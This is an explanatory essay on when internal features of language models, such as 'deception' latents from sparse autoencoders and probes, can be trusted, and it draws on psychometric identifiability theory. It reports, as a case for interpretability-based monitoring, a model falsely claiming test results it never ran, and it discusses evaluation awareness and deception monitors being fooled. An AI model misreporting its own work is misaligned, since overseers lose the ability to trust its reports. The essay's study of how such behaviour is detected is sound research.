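# When do latent states recovered from neural networks correspond to human concepts?

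## What is claimed when a feature inside a model is called "deception"?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes many intermediate numbers, and no engineer chooses what they should mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do. Researchers look for recurring internal states, usually called features, and give them ordinary names such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "errors in code", "sycophancy" and "deception". Psychologists have long done something similar, inferring traits they can't observe directly, such as anxiety and extraversion, from answers to questionnaires. Psychometrics, the science of such measurement, has established a good deal about when these inferences are sound and when a trait's name is justified.

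Developers now use names like "deception" in the safety assessments of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "fabrication awareness" and "awareness of wrongdoing" among the internal states its analysts found, mostly in an early version of the model. Readers cannot inspect these states and must rely on the names alone.

### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation with *D* numbers is a point in a *D*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is also a list of *D* numbers. Multiplying an activation **x** and a direction **v** entry by entry and adding up the products gives **x** · **v**, which measures how far **x** lies along **v**.

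A neuron, a single unit that outputs a single number, usually doesn't stand for one concept. Interpretability researchers commonly explain this with two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network also fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

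Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are evenly spaced around a circle, with A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so we can't distinguish B from C by that value alone. But only A gives a positive reading along A's direction, and the same is true of B and C along theirs. This scheme depends on concepts rarely occurring together. If B and C occur together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three do, every reading is 0.

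### Three ways to obtain a named direction

If the guess is right, a researcher who wants the concepts has to find the directions first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for doing this without saying in advance what to look for. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, the dictionary, whose length is its width. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their encoder computes how strongly each entry *i* of the dictionary is active:

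$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active entries:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here *F* is the width, **d**ᵢ is the direction belonging to entry *i*, and the weights **w**ᵢ and offset *b*ᵢ define the rule for when the entry is active. The direction and rule together form a latent. Templeton and colleagues call the latents features. It is safer to keep "feature" for the property of the model that somebody claims a latent captures, because the dispute is about whether the two match.

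Training adjusts all these numbers to make one quantity small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big]$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalises activity, so that training favours reconstructions with few active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying by the length of **d**ᵢ prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and stretching every **d**ᵢ to compensate, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Nothing in the formula refers to bridges, bugs or lies, so any human meaning a latent has is a by-product of training to reconstruct accurately with few active latents.

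Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Newer designs enforce sparsity more directly. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, uses two of them: JumpReLU, which zeroes any latent below its learned threshold, and TopK, which keeps only the *k* strongest latents.

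Reading latents seems to have an advantage over reading neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. They also had a language model write descriptions of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then predict from each description where the unit would be active. The predictions were significantly better for the latents, so latents are easier to interpret, at least on average. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes the wider usefulness of the method as still under debate.

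A probe works the other way round and starts from the name. The researcher collects texts, marks each one as having the property or lacking it, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, typically

$$p(\text{property} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

The direction is the trained weights **w**, and its name comes from whoever labelled the examples. Even so, the name can drift from what the labels recorded. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recall that Azaria and Mitchell showed in 2023 that a probe could read from a model's activations whether an input statement was true. Azaria and Mitchell titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", although whether a statement is true is a different question from whether the model is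 lying.

The difference-in-means direction needs no training at all. The researcher takes the average activation over examples with the property and subtracts the average over examples without it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{with}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{without}}$$

The difference between the group averages, **v**, is usually not the direction a probe would give. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹**v**, which discounts the noisy coordinates that subtraction leaves at full size. So two researchers can get different "deception directions" from the same examples. Both directions also reflect anything else that separates the groups. If the deceptive examples come from novels and the honest ones from encyclopaedias, the result is partly a direction for fiction, and testing it on more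 text from the same sources will not expose the problem.

### How a latent gets its label

After training, a latent has an index number but no label, so someone has to write one. Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and read the top ones. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20. A person, or a language model given the passages, then writes a phrase that covers them.

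Calling a feature "deception" is a hypothesis, which can be tested in the way Scaling Monosemanticity tested latent 1013764 of its smallest dictionary. The latent was active on a Python function in which someone had typed "rihgt" for the variable "right". It was also active on the same typo in C and Scheme, which ruled out "Python typo" as its label. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in a sentence of English directions, which ruled out "typo". It was active again on code with no misspelling but with a division by zero or an invalid input, which ruled out "typo in code" and left "errors in code". When the latent was set to three times its normal maximum and the prompt contained correct code, the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When it was set to a strongly negative value and the code was faulty, the model printed the result the code would have given without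 the bug.

A researcher ruled out each of those rival labels by thinking of a text that would distinguish it from the others. No one does that by hand for millions of latents, so most labels rest on automatic scoring. Templeton and colleagues chose four latents whose meaning looked clear and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activating passages for each, on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). Passages that activated the latent strongly scored better than those that activated it weakly, so a label based only on the strongest activations may not describe the weaker ones. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is faintly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transit infrastructure is faintly active on assembly instructions about which hole a part goes through.

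This scoring also measures only specificity, the researchers' term for whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They report more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. They did find that the bridge latent responds to the opening line of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Sensitivity matters more for a monitor meant to catch deception, since a latent that is active only on deception can still miss most of it.

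A further concern is that one Claude model graded the labels on another Claude model's latents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of a later safety assessment, raises the concern that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. That concern applies to this grading too.

Researchers can fix the concepts beforehand instead of labelling latents afterwards. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* uses pairings of a grammatical position and a word, such as "see" as the verb, and measures how often a latent is more active on sentences that contain the pairing than on sentences that lack it. This works well for verbs, but for deception somebody would first have to mark which sentences contain it, which is the same difficulty as with the probe.

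The states in the Mythos 5.1 assessment come from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which does not use a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, in which one language model turns a single activation into a written description and a second rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. In one coding session, Mythos 5.1 reported test results although it could not run code. According to Anthropic, the descriptions at those tokens included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The label here is a whole sentence, which makes it more persuasive. But a close match shows that the sentence carries enough information to rebuild the activation, not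 that the sentence is true.

### Latent variables and constructs

In psychometrics, a latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes and that analysts infer from observed data, such as answers to a questionnaire. Suppose a few thousand people answer fifty questions about parties, strangers and quiet evenings at home, and people who say yes to some questions tend to say yes to certain others. The standard assumption is that each person's position on the latent variable produces this pattern, so the answers are no longer correlated among people with the same position. If the latent variable is membership of a group rather than a position on a scale, the groups are called latent classes.

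In factor analysis, the classic method for scales, the model of one person's answers **x** is

$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta_j\,\boldsymbol{\lambda}_j + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

where **μ** holds the average answers, ηⱼ is the person's position on trait *j*, **λ**ⱼ lists how strongly each question reflects that trait, and **ε** is whatever remains. Apart from the remainder, this has the same form as the decoder equation of a sparse autoencoder.

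| | Psychometrics | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | people | texts, token by token |
| Recorded for each case | answers to test items | the numbers in the activation |
| Inferred | position on a trait, or class membership | strength of a latent, or score along a direction |
| Named | a construct, such as anxiety | a feature, such as deception |

A construct is the attribute a measure is meant to capture, whereas a latent variable is calculated from the answers. The construct comes from theory and ordinary speech, which also commit us to claims about it. For example, anxiety should rise before an operation, and it should not be the same thing as low mood. If "yes" is always the anxious answer on a questionnaire, a correct calculation can yield a tidy latent variable that partly reflects how readily people say yes to anything, and calling that variable "anxiety" would be partly wrong.

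The parallel with psychological testing is imperfect. Factor analysis explains many answers by a few traits, whereas a sparse autoencoder explains each activation with a dictionary far longer than the activation itself, so only the preference for sparsity narrows down the possible solutions. This makes it more pressing to ask whether the data single out one dictionary (the problem of identifiability). A test author also writes the questions with the construct in mind, whereas nobody designed the coordinates of an activation to measure a concept. However, interpretability researchers, unlike psychologists, can set a latent to a chosen value, leave the rest of the input alone, and watch what the model does.

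### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who points to a latent and announces "this is the deception feature" has made three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the state is recoverable. If another team trained a dictionary on the same model from a different random start, they should find a latent with nearly the same direction, active on nearly the same texts. If they don't, the name describes an artifact of one training run.

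Another claim is that the model uses the state. A probe can read information from the activations even if that information plays no part in producing the output. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this objection to the early truth probes. According to Williams and colleagues, they argued that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if it also drives behaviour in a way that suits its content. Showing that the model uses a state requires intervening on it, either by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by ablation, which removes one.

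To call a feature "deception" is also to claim that the name fits. Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state itself, and its content, which is what the state represents. Retraining and steering mainly test the vehicle, while "deception" is a strong claim about content. On the standard philosophical view, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something false that one does not believe. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest mistakes all involve falsehoods but are neither deception nor lies.

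So the name can be wrong even when the other two claims are true. Suppose a latent is active on betrayals in novels, news reports of fraud and advice on bluffing at poker. It is recoverable, because every newly trained dictionary contains it, and the model uses it, because increasing its activation makes the characters in the model's stories begin to scheme. But it is also strongly active while the model gives a pensioner an accurate account of how a telephone scam works, and inactive while the model tells a customer that it has run tests it never ran. "Deception as a subject" would be a fair label for this latent, while "the model is deceiving" would be wrong in both cases. The word "deception" alone could mean either. Templeton and colleagues gave much the same warning about their own deception latents, noting that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different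 things.

Safety assessments have begun to separate these claims, though only partly. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge score transcripts from 1 to 10 for internal states such as evaluation awareness, the recognition that a situation is a test. The scale appears in the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A 1 means that the state is absent, 2 to 5 that the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more that the readouts tie the state to a concrete choice. Of the audit transcripts, 43% scored 6 or more. The scale distinguishes a state's presence from its use with some care, but it assumes that the state has been named correctly.

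A label may also be accurate but too broad to act on. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that an interpretability tool might label deceptive because each conceals something the model has information about. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with sharp chest pain and directs them to emergency care instead. A developer who removed every circuit with that label would remove two safeguards along with the one threat.

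## When do observed data determine the hidden classes?

Two research teams can recover different hidden states because an algorithm stopped at a poor solution, or because several solutions fit the data equally well. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible set of parameters. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the problem with coins. Anyone who flips a biased coin often enough learns its probability of heads. Suppose instead that a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same results as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. More flips or a better estimation method can't separate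 the two, because the model gives them the same probability of heads.

### The latent class model

Statisticians have closely studied when observed data determine latent classes. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld introduced latent class analysis in 1950, and psychologists now use it widely. In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) found 313 latent class analyses in a random tenth of the recent psychology articles that mention the method in their abstracts.

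Suppose a questionnaire has *p* yes/no items and the population consists of *r* hidden classes. Class *i* makes up a share πᵢ of the population, its weight, and each of its members says yes to item *j* with probability θᵢⱼ. Within each class, the answers are independent of one another, an assumption called local independence. The share of people who give a particular pattern of answers is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_p)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\pi_i\prod_{j=1}^{p}\theta_{ij}^{\,x_j}(1-\theta_{ij})^{1-x_j}$$

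where *x*ⱼ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Local independence does most of the work here. Without it, a single class could produce any pattern of correlations, and there would be nothing left for hidden classes to explain.

Even with unlimited respondents, we would learn only the exact share who give each of the 2ᵖ answer patterns. So the classes are identifiable only if these shares determine the class weights and the answer probabilities within each class.

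With two items it doesn't. Take one item about enjoying parties and another about talking to strangers, and two classes, A and B, of equal size. These two sets of probabilities give identical tables:

| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to parties, A and B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Yes to strangers, A and B | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.725 and 0.275 |
| Share saying yes to both | ½(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.34 | ½(0.6525 + 0.0275) = 0.34 |
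| Share saying yes to parties only | ½(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.16 | ½(0.2475 + 0.0725) = 0.16 |
| Share saying yes to strangers only | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Share saying no to both | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Infinitely many other solutions fit the table. If the probabilities are 0.5 ± *a* for parties and 0.5 ± *b* for strangers, the share saying yes to both is 0.25 + *ab*, and the other shares follow from it. The table therefore determines only that *ab* = 0.09, so any *a* from 0.18 to 0.5 works if *b* = 0.09/*a*. The choice of solution also affects the class probabilities for individuals. Someone who enjoys parties but avoids strangers has a 50% chance of belonging to class A under the first solution and a 77% chance under the second.

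A third item, with probabilities 0.5 ± *c*, resolves this. The three pairs of items reveal *ab*, *ac* and *bc*, and because

$$a^2=\frac{(ab)(ac)}{bc}$$

they fix the size of *a*, and of *b* and *c* in the same way. The one remaining freedom is to reverse the signs of all three, which merely exchanges A and B. Statisticians call this label swapping. Analysts can number *r* classes in *r*! ways (6 for three classes, 3,628,800 for ten), and every numbering gives the same table. They usually disregard this and ask only for a solution that is unique up to relabelling.

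### Strict, local and generic identifiability

The calculation for three items fails if *c* is zero. Both classes then answer the third item alike, so *ac* and *bc* are zero and the data no longer determine *a* and *b* individually. The data also can't determine the sizes of two classes that have identical probabilities on every item, since moving people from one to the other doesn't change the table.

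A model is strictly identifiable if no two sets of parameters give the same table, unless they differ only in how the classes are labelled. Exceptions like *c* = 0 rule this out for latent class models with yes/no items, as Gyllenberg and colleagues established in 1994, according to *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (Ouyang and Xu, 2021). Local identifiability requires only that no nearby set of parameters gives the same table, though a more distant one may. Generic identifiability allows exceptions anywhere as long as they have measure zero, so parameters drawn at random would almost surely miss them. The single value *c* = 0 is such an exception.

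In *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) argue that generic identifiability is the right standard for data analysis. Researchers had used these models for decades, for example to identify bacteria, even though the models are not strictly identifiable. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) goes further and describes the difference between the two standards as negligible in practice.

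That is probably too generous, because real data can come close to an exception without being one. If *a* and *b* are 0.3 and *c* is 0.01, then *ac* is 0.003, while the sampling error with a thousand respondents is about 0.008. The parameters are identifiable, but nobody could estimate them from that sample. Analysts also often restrict a model in advance. In the educational tests that Ouyang and Xu discuss, each class is a combination of mastered skills, and the test's designer specifies which skills each question requires. This restriction confines the parameters to a thin slice of their full range, and the whole slice could lie among the exceptions. General theorems about unrestricted models therefore don't directly apply to restricted ones.

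### Why counting parameters is not enough

An obvious check is to compare the number of unknown parameters with the number of independent values in the data. A model with two classes and two items has five parameters (one free weight and four probabilities), but the table has only three independent values, so the failure above is expected.

In 1974, the statistician Leo Goodman described a less obvious failure in a model with three classes and four yes/no items. The model has twelve probabilities and two free weights, or 14 parameters in total. The table has 16 shares that must add up to one, so it has 15 free numbers. Although that is more than the number of parameters, Allman and colleagues explain that the tables this model can produce fill only 13 dimensions. From a typical solution, an analyst can therefore change the classes continuously while the table stays exactly the same, so the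 model is not even locally identifiable.

An ordinary analysis can appear sound in this situation. Muthén & Muthén (2010), the company behind the statistics program Mplus, published a run of Goodman's model on answers from 216 respondents. The model fitted well (a chi-square of 0.42 on one nominal degree of freedom) and gave classes of 22%, 12% and 67%. The two best random starts reached the same likelihood to three decimal places, but this isn't evidence that they found the same classes, because every point on the curve has the same likelihood. Mplus issued a warning that the model might not be identified. The problem also showed in the smallest class, where one answer had an estimated probability of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.77, which is very large for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1.

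Default software settings can hide the signs that a model is unidentified. In Statistical Innovations' *Exercise I*, a training exercise for latent class software, students repeatedly fit an unidentified model and get different estimates with the same fit. When they restore the default "Bayes constant", which adds a little prior information, solutions with the same fit have the same estimates. This agreement comes from the added prior information, because the respondents' answers still don't determine a single set of estimates.

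Catalisano, Geramita and Gimigliano (2008) proved in *Secant Varieties of (P^1) X .... X (P^1) (n-times) are NOT Defective* that Goodman's case is the only combination of classes and yes/no items for which the dimension falls below what a parameter count predicts. When the dimension matches the count, the solutions don't form a continuous curve, but there may still be several isolated ones. Bocci and Chiantini (2011), in *On the identifiability of binary Segre products*, found exactly two for five classes and five items. A parameter count would not reveal the second solution, since the model has 29 parameters and the data supply 31 free numbers. Bocci and Chiantini worked with complex numbers, so the second solution need not consist of genuine probabilities.

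### Kruskal's condition

The mathematician Joseph Kruskal pointed out that two items never determine two or more classes, however many answer options the items have. For three observed variables, he found a condition that guarantees uniqueness. For each variable, write out a matrix with one row per class, containing that class's probabilities for the possible answers. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* such that, in every selection of *I* rows, no row is a weighted sum of the others. It measures how well the variable keeps the classes apart. If two classes have the same row, for example, it drops to 1. When every class has some members, the parameters are unique up to relabelling if

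$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ \ge\ 2r+2$$

No single variable has to separate all the classes, because a higher Kruskal rank for one variable can make up for a lower rank for another. But a variable's rank can't exceed the number of classes or the number of its answer options. For two classes the required total is 6, which three yes/no items can reach with 2 + 2 + 2. If one item doesn't distinguish the classes, the total is 5 and the guarantee no longer holds, just as the earlier calculation failed at *c* = 0. Three classes require a total of 8. Three yes/no items can't reach that, but three items with three options each usually do.

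Allman and colleagues extended this to longer questionnaires by bundling the items into three groups and treating each group as one variable. Two yes/no items have four joint answers, so a bundle can distinguish more classes than a single item. Five items in groups of two, two and one give 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, exactly what four classes require. Goodman's four items give at best 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 for three classes, one short. Choosing the best grouping in general, they proved that *r* classes are generically identifiable from *p* yes/no items whenever

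$$p\ \ge\ 2\lceil \log_2 r\rceil+1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the number of classes therefore costs at most two more items. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, and geometers have since improved it a good deal. Bocci and Chiantini raised the guaranteed number of classes for questionnaires of six or more items. Casarotti and Mella (2019), in *From non Defectivity to Identifiability*, brought it to within one of the largest number that a parameter count permits:

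| Yes/no items | Most classes a parameter count permits | Allman and colleagues | Bocci and Chiantini | Casarotti and Mella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | not covered | 4 |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| 10 | 93 | 16 | 51 | 92 |

The theorems assume that the table of answer patterns is known exactly, so the last row is not a recommendation to look for 92 classes with a ten-item questionnaire. Ten items have 1,024 answer patterns, so a thousand respondents would supply only about one response per pattern on average. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (2013) proves a version of Kruskal's theorem that tolerates small errors in the table. Under a stronger form of his condition, the solution is still unique up to a small error.

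All these results take the number of classes as given. Allman and colleagues describe this assumption as crucial to their method and leave open how to find the number. Qing and Xu (2025) make the same assumption in *Latent Class Analysis with Arbitrary-Distribution Responses*, which extends the model from yes/no answers to any real numbers, the form that a network's activations take. The assumption is needed because models with different numbers of classes can produce the same table. Splitting a class into two with identical answer probabilities adds a class without changing the table. At the extreme, a model can reproduce any table by giving each answer pattern its own class, whose members always answer that way. Choosing the number therefore requires some further principle, and Sorgente and colleagues call the choice a "critical but subjective decision".

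### Rotating the factors

Latent variables that are scales instead of classes are ambiguous in a different way. The table below gives an example with four school tests and two uncorrelated, normally distributed factors. The numbers are loadings, which express how strongly each test reflects each factor. The last two columns show the loadings after rotating the factors by 45 degrees.

| Test | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
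|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.64 in both versions, apart from rounding, and vocabulary and arithmetic at 0. But a psychologist would name the original factors "verbal ability" and "numerical ability", and the rotated ones something like "general ability" and "a leaning towards words over numbers". These are different theories of the mind that fit the test scores equally well.

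In the factor model of the previous section, let **Λ** be the matrix whose columns are the loadings **λ**ⱼ, and let **R** be any rotation. Then

$$\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\boldsymbol{\eta}=(\boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{R})(\mathbf{R}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\eta})$$

Uncorrelated normal factors with equal variances form a round cloud of points, so for any rotation **R**, the rotated factors **R**ᵀ**η** have the same distribution as the originals. The rotated loadings **ΛR** therefore fit the data exactly as well as **Λ**.

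So analysts choose a rotation by an added criterion, usually simplicity. The best-known is varimax, proposed by Henry Kaiser in 1958, which favours factors with a few large loadings and many near zero. It would choose "verbal" and "numerical" here. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, observe that rotations have survived for nearly a century because they often make factors easier to interpret. Ease of interpretation is a weak reason to think that a factor is real, but they also give a stronger reason. If the factors are independent and not normally distributed, their cloud isn't round, and its shape carries information about the correct rotation. They show that varimax can use this information when the factors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution.

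The same idea underlies independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to normal than the variables themselves, so the method looks for combinations of the data that are as far from normal as possible. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the basic method recovers independent, non-normal factors, but not their order or scale. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), this guarantee fails if two or more factors are normal. It also fails if the factors combine in an arbitrary nonlinear way, unless the analyst has further information, such as the order of observations in time.

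The basic theorem requires factors that are not normally distributed. This is somewhat encouraging for sparse autoencoders, because a latent that is zero on most tokens and large on a few is very far from normal. But the theorem also requires the factors to be independent and no more numerous than the observed variables. Concepts such as fraud and money tend to occur together, and a sparse autoencoder has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. Researchers therefore have to test whether two training runs learn the same latents.

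A recent result suggests that exact uniqueness may be too much to ask in any case. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study yes/no items that depend on continuous traits, without assuming that the traits are normally distributed. The analyst has to estimate the shape of their distribution as well. Exact identifiability then fails for almost every set of parameters. If one item becomes slightly easier, for example, a small change in the distribution of the trait can compensate perfectly. But under suitable conditions the remaining ambiguity is at most

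$$C\,e^{-c(\log p)^2}$$

for some positive constants *C* and *c*, which shrinks faster than any power of the number of items *p*. A long questionnaire can therefore give accurate estimates even though no finite questionnaire gives a unique answer. Cui and Xu fix the number of traits in advance, however, and they measure the ambiguity after setting rotation aside. Adding items doesn't reduce the freedom to rotate, so the analyst still needs a criterion such as varimax before there are particular factors to name.

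### A unique solution still has no name

Even if the data determine the classes completely, the output is a set of weights and probabilities, and researchers have to name the classes themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence literacy profiles and workforce readiness among pre-professional nursing students* sorted 712 students into classes C1, C2 and C3. C1 had the lowest average scores on all five dimensions of the questionnaire and C3 the highest, so the researchers named the classes low, moderate and high AI literacy, taking the order from the data and the word "literacy" from the questionnaire.

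Data can sometimes separate two classes without showing which is which. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) considers a language model that judges the same item several times. If the judgments are independent given the item's true status, three are enough to identify two classes up to relabelling. Suppose the judge is looking for deceptive transcripts, and the analysis finds one class with 30% of the transcripts, of which the judge flags 80%, and another with the remaining 70%, of which it flags 10%. Two interpretations fit these numbers equally well. Either the smaller class is deceptive and the judge is fairly good, or the larger class is deceptive and the judge misses 90% of it while flagging 80% of the honest transcripts. The paper excludes the second interpretation by assuming that the judge does better than chance, meaning that its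 two error rates add up to less than one. If the judge is systematically fooled, this assumption would lead us to label the honest transcripts deceptive, without making the fit any worse.

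## Does training a sparse autoencoder twice give the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Two researchers who train on the same activations with different seeds can get different dictionaries, and a latent that one labels "deception" may have no counterpart in the other's dictionary.

### Consistent and correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties that earlier work usually treated as one. A method is statistically identifiable if independent training runs give the same result, and structurally identifiable if that result also matches the factors that generated the data. Both definitions ignore harmless differences, such as the order of the latents, and allow a small error ε.

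A structurally identifiable method must be consistent from run to run, because if every run lands within ε of the true factors, any two runs are within 2ε of each other. But a method can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Suppose a model has orthogonal directions for fraud and money, and both are always active together at equal strength in the training text. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations perfectly and incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents (1.41 against 2, if each concept has strength 1). Every well-trained run will therefore learn the same single latent in place of the model's two states.

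Anyone with enough computing power can test run-to-run identifiability by training the autoencoder again and comparing the features. Testing structural identifiability requires knowing the true factors behind the data, and nobody has a list of those factors for a language model.

Structural identifiability also depends on assumptions that don't come from the data. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved the best-known result of this kind in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). At the time, researchers hoped to learn, without labels, a separate variable for each independent factor behind a set of images, such as an object's size and colour. The theorem shows that any such factors can be mixed into new ones, each depending on all the old ones, without changing their joint distribution. With a suitably adjusted generator, the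 new factors produce the same images. Even unlimited unlabelled data therefore can't distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones unless the researcher assumes something more about the factors or how they produce the data.

The 2026 paper, which Locatello co-authored, assumes that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the function that turns them into data does not distort distances much. Under these assumptions, an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis should nearly recover the factors. Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image collections with known factors. They scored how far each learned variable encoded a single factor, with 1 as the maximum. The combined method averaged 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the autoencoder alone and 0.59 for the best of three specialised methods. Adding independent component analysis therefore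 improved recovery but left it far from complete.

### When sparsity fixes the directions

Sparse autoencoders instead assume that only a few concepts are active at a time, which can remove the freedom to rotate found in factor analysis. For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and four concepts point east (1, 0), north (0, 1), west (−1, 0) and south (0, −1), with each input containing one concept at strength 1. A dictionary with these four directions reconstructs every input with one latent, at a sparsity penalty of 1. If the dictionary is turned by 45 degrees, each input needs two latents at strength 0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. If only one latent can be active, the turned dictionary reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Training therefore favours the original directions under either the penalty or the one-latent limit.

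Now spread the inputs evenly around the circle, as might happen if a model represented compass bearings as a continuous quantity. With one active latent, a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction has a squared error of sin² φ. Four evenly spaced directions leave no point more than 45 degrees (π/4) away, so the average error is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_{-\pi/4}^{\pi/4}\sin^2\varphi\,d\varphi=\frac12-\frac1\pi\approx 0.18$$

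Turning the dictionary by 45 degrees, or any other angle, changes which points lie near a direction but not how many, so the average error stays at 0.18. Allowing two active latents doesn't distinguish the two dictionaries either, because both then reconstruct every point exactly and have the same average penalty of 4/π, or about 1.27.

One run could therefore produce latents for north, east, south and west, and another for north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. Each label would describe its latent accurately, but we couldn't conclude from either run that the model divides the compass into four parts, or into those four in particular. More data or a better training algorithm wouldn't settle the question. The runs would agree only on the plane that contains the circle.

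### What a reproducible dictionary requires

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, turn run-to-run identifiability into a precise definition for this method. Let **f**(**x**) list how strongly each latent is active on input **x** in one run, and let the columns of *D* be the directions. The same symbols with a prime belong to another run. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, some matrix Π satisfies

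$$\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})-\Pi\,\mathbf{f}'(\mathbf{x})\|\le\epsilon_z\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|D-D'\Pi^{\top}\|\le\epsilon_D$$

for almost every input. Π may only reorder the latents and reverse their signs. Because the same Π has to work in both inequalities, the runs must agree on the directions and also on when and how strongly each latent is active.

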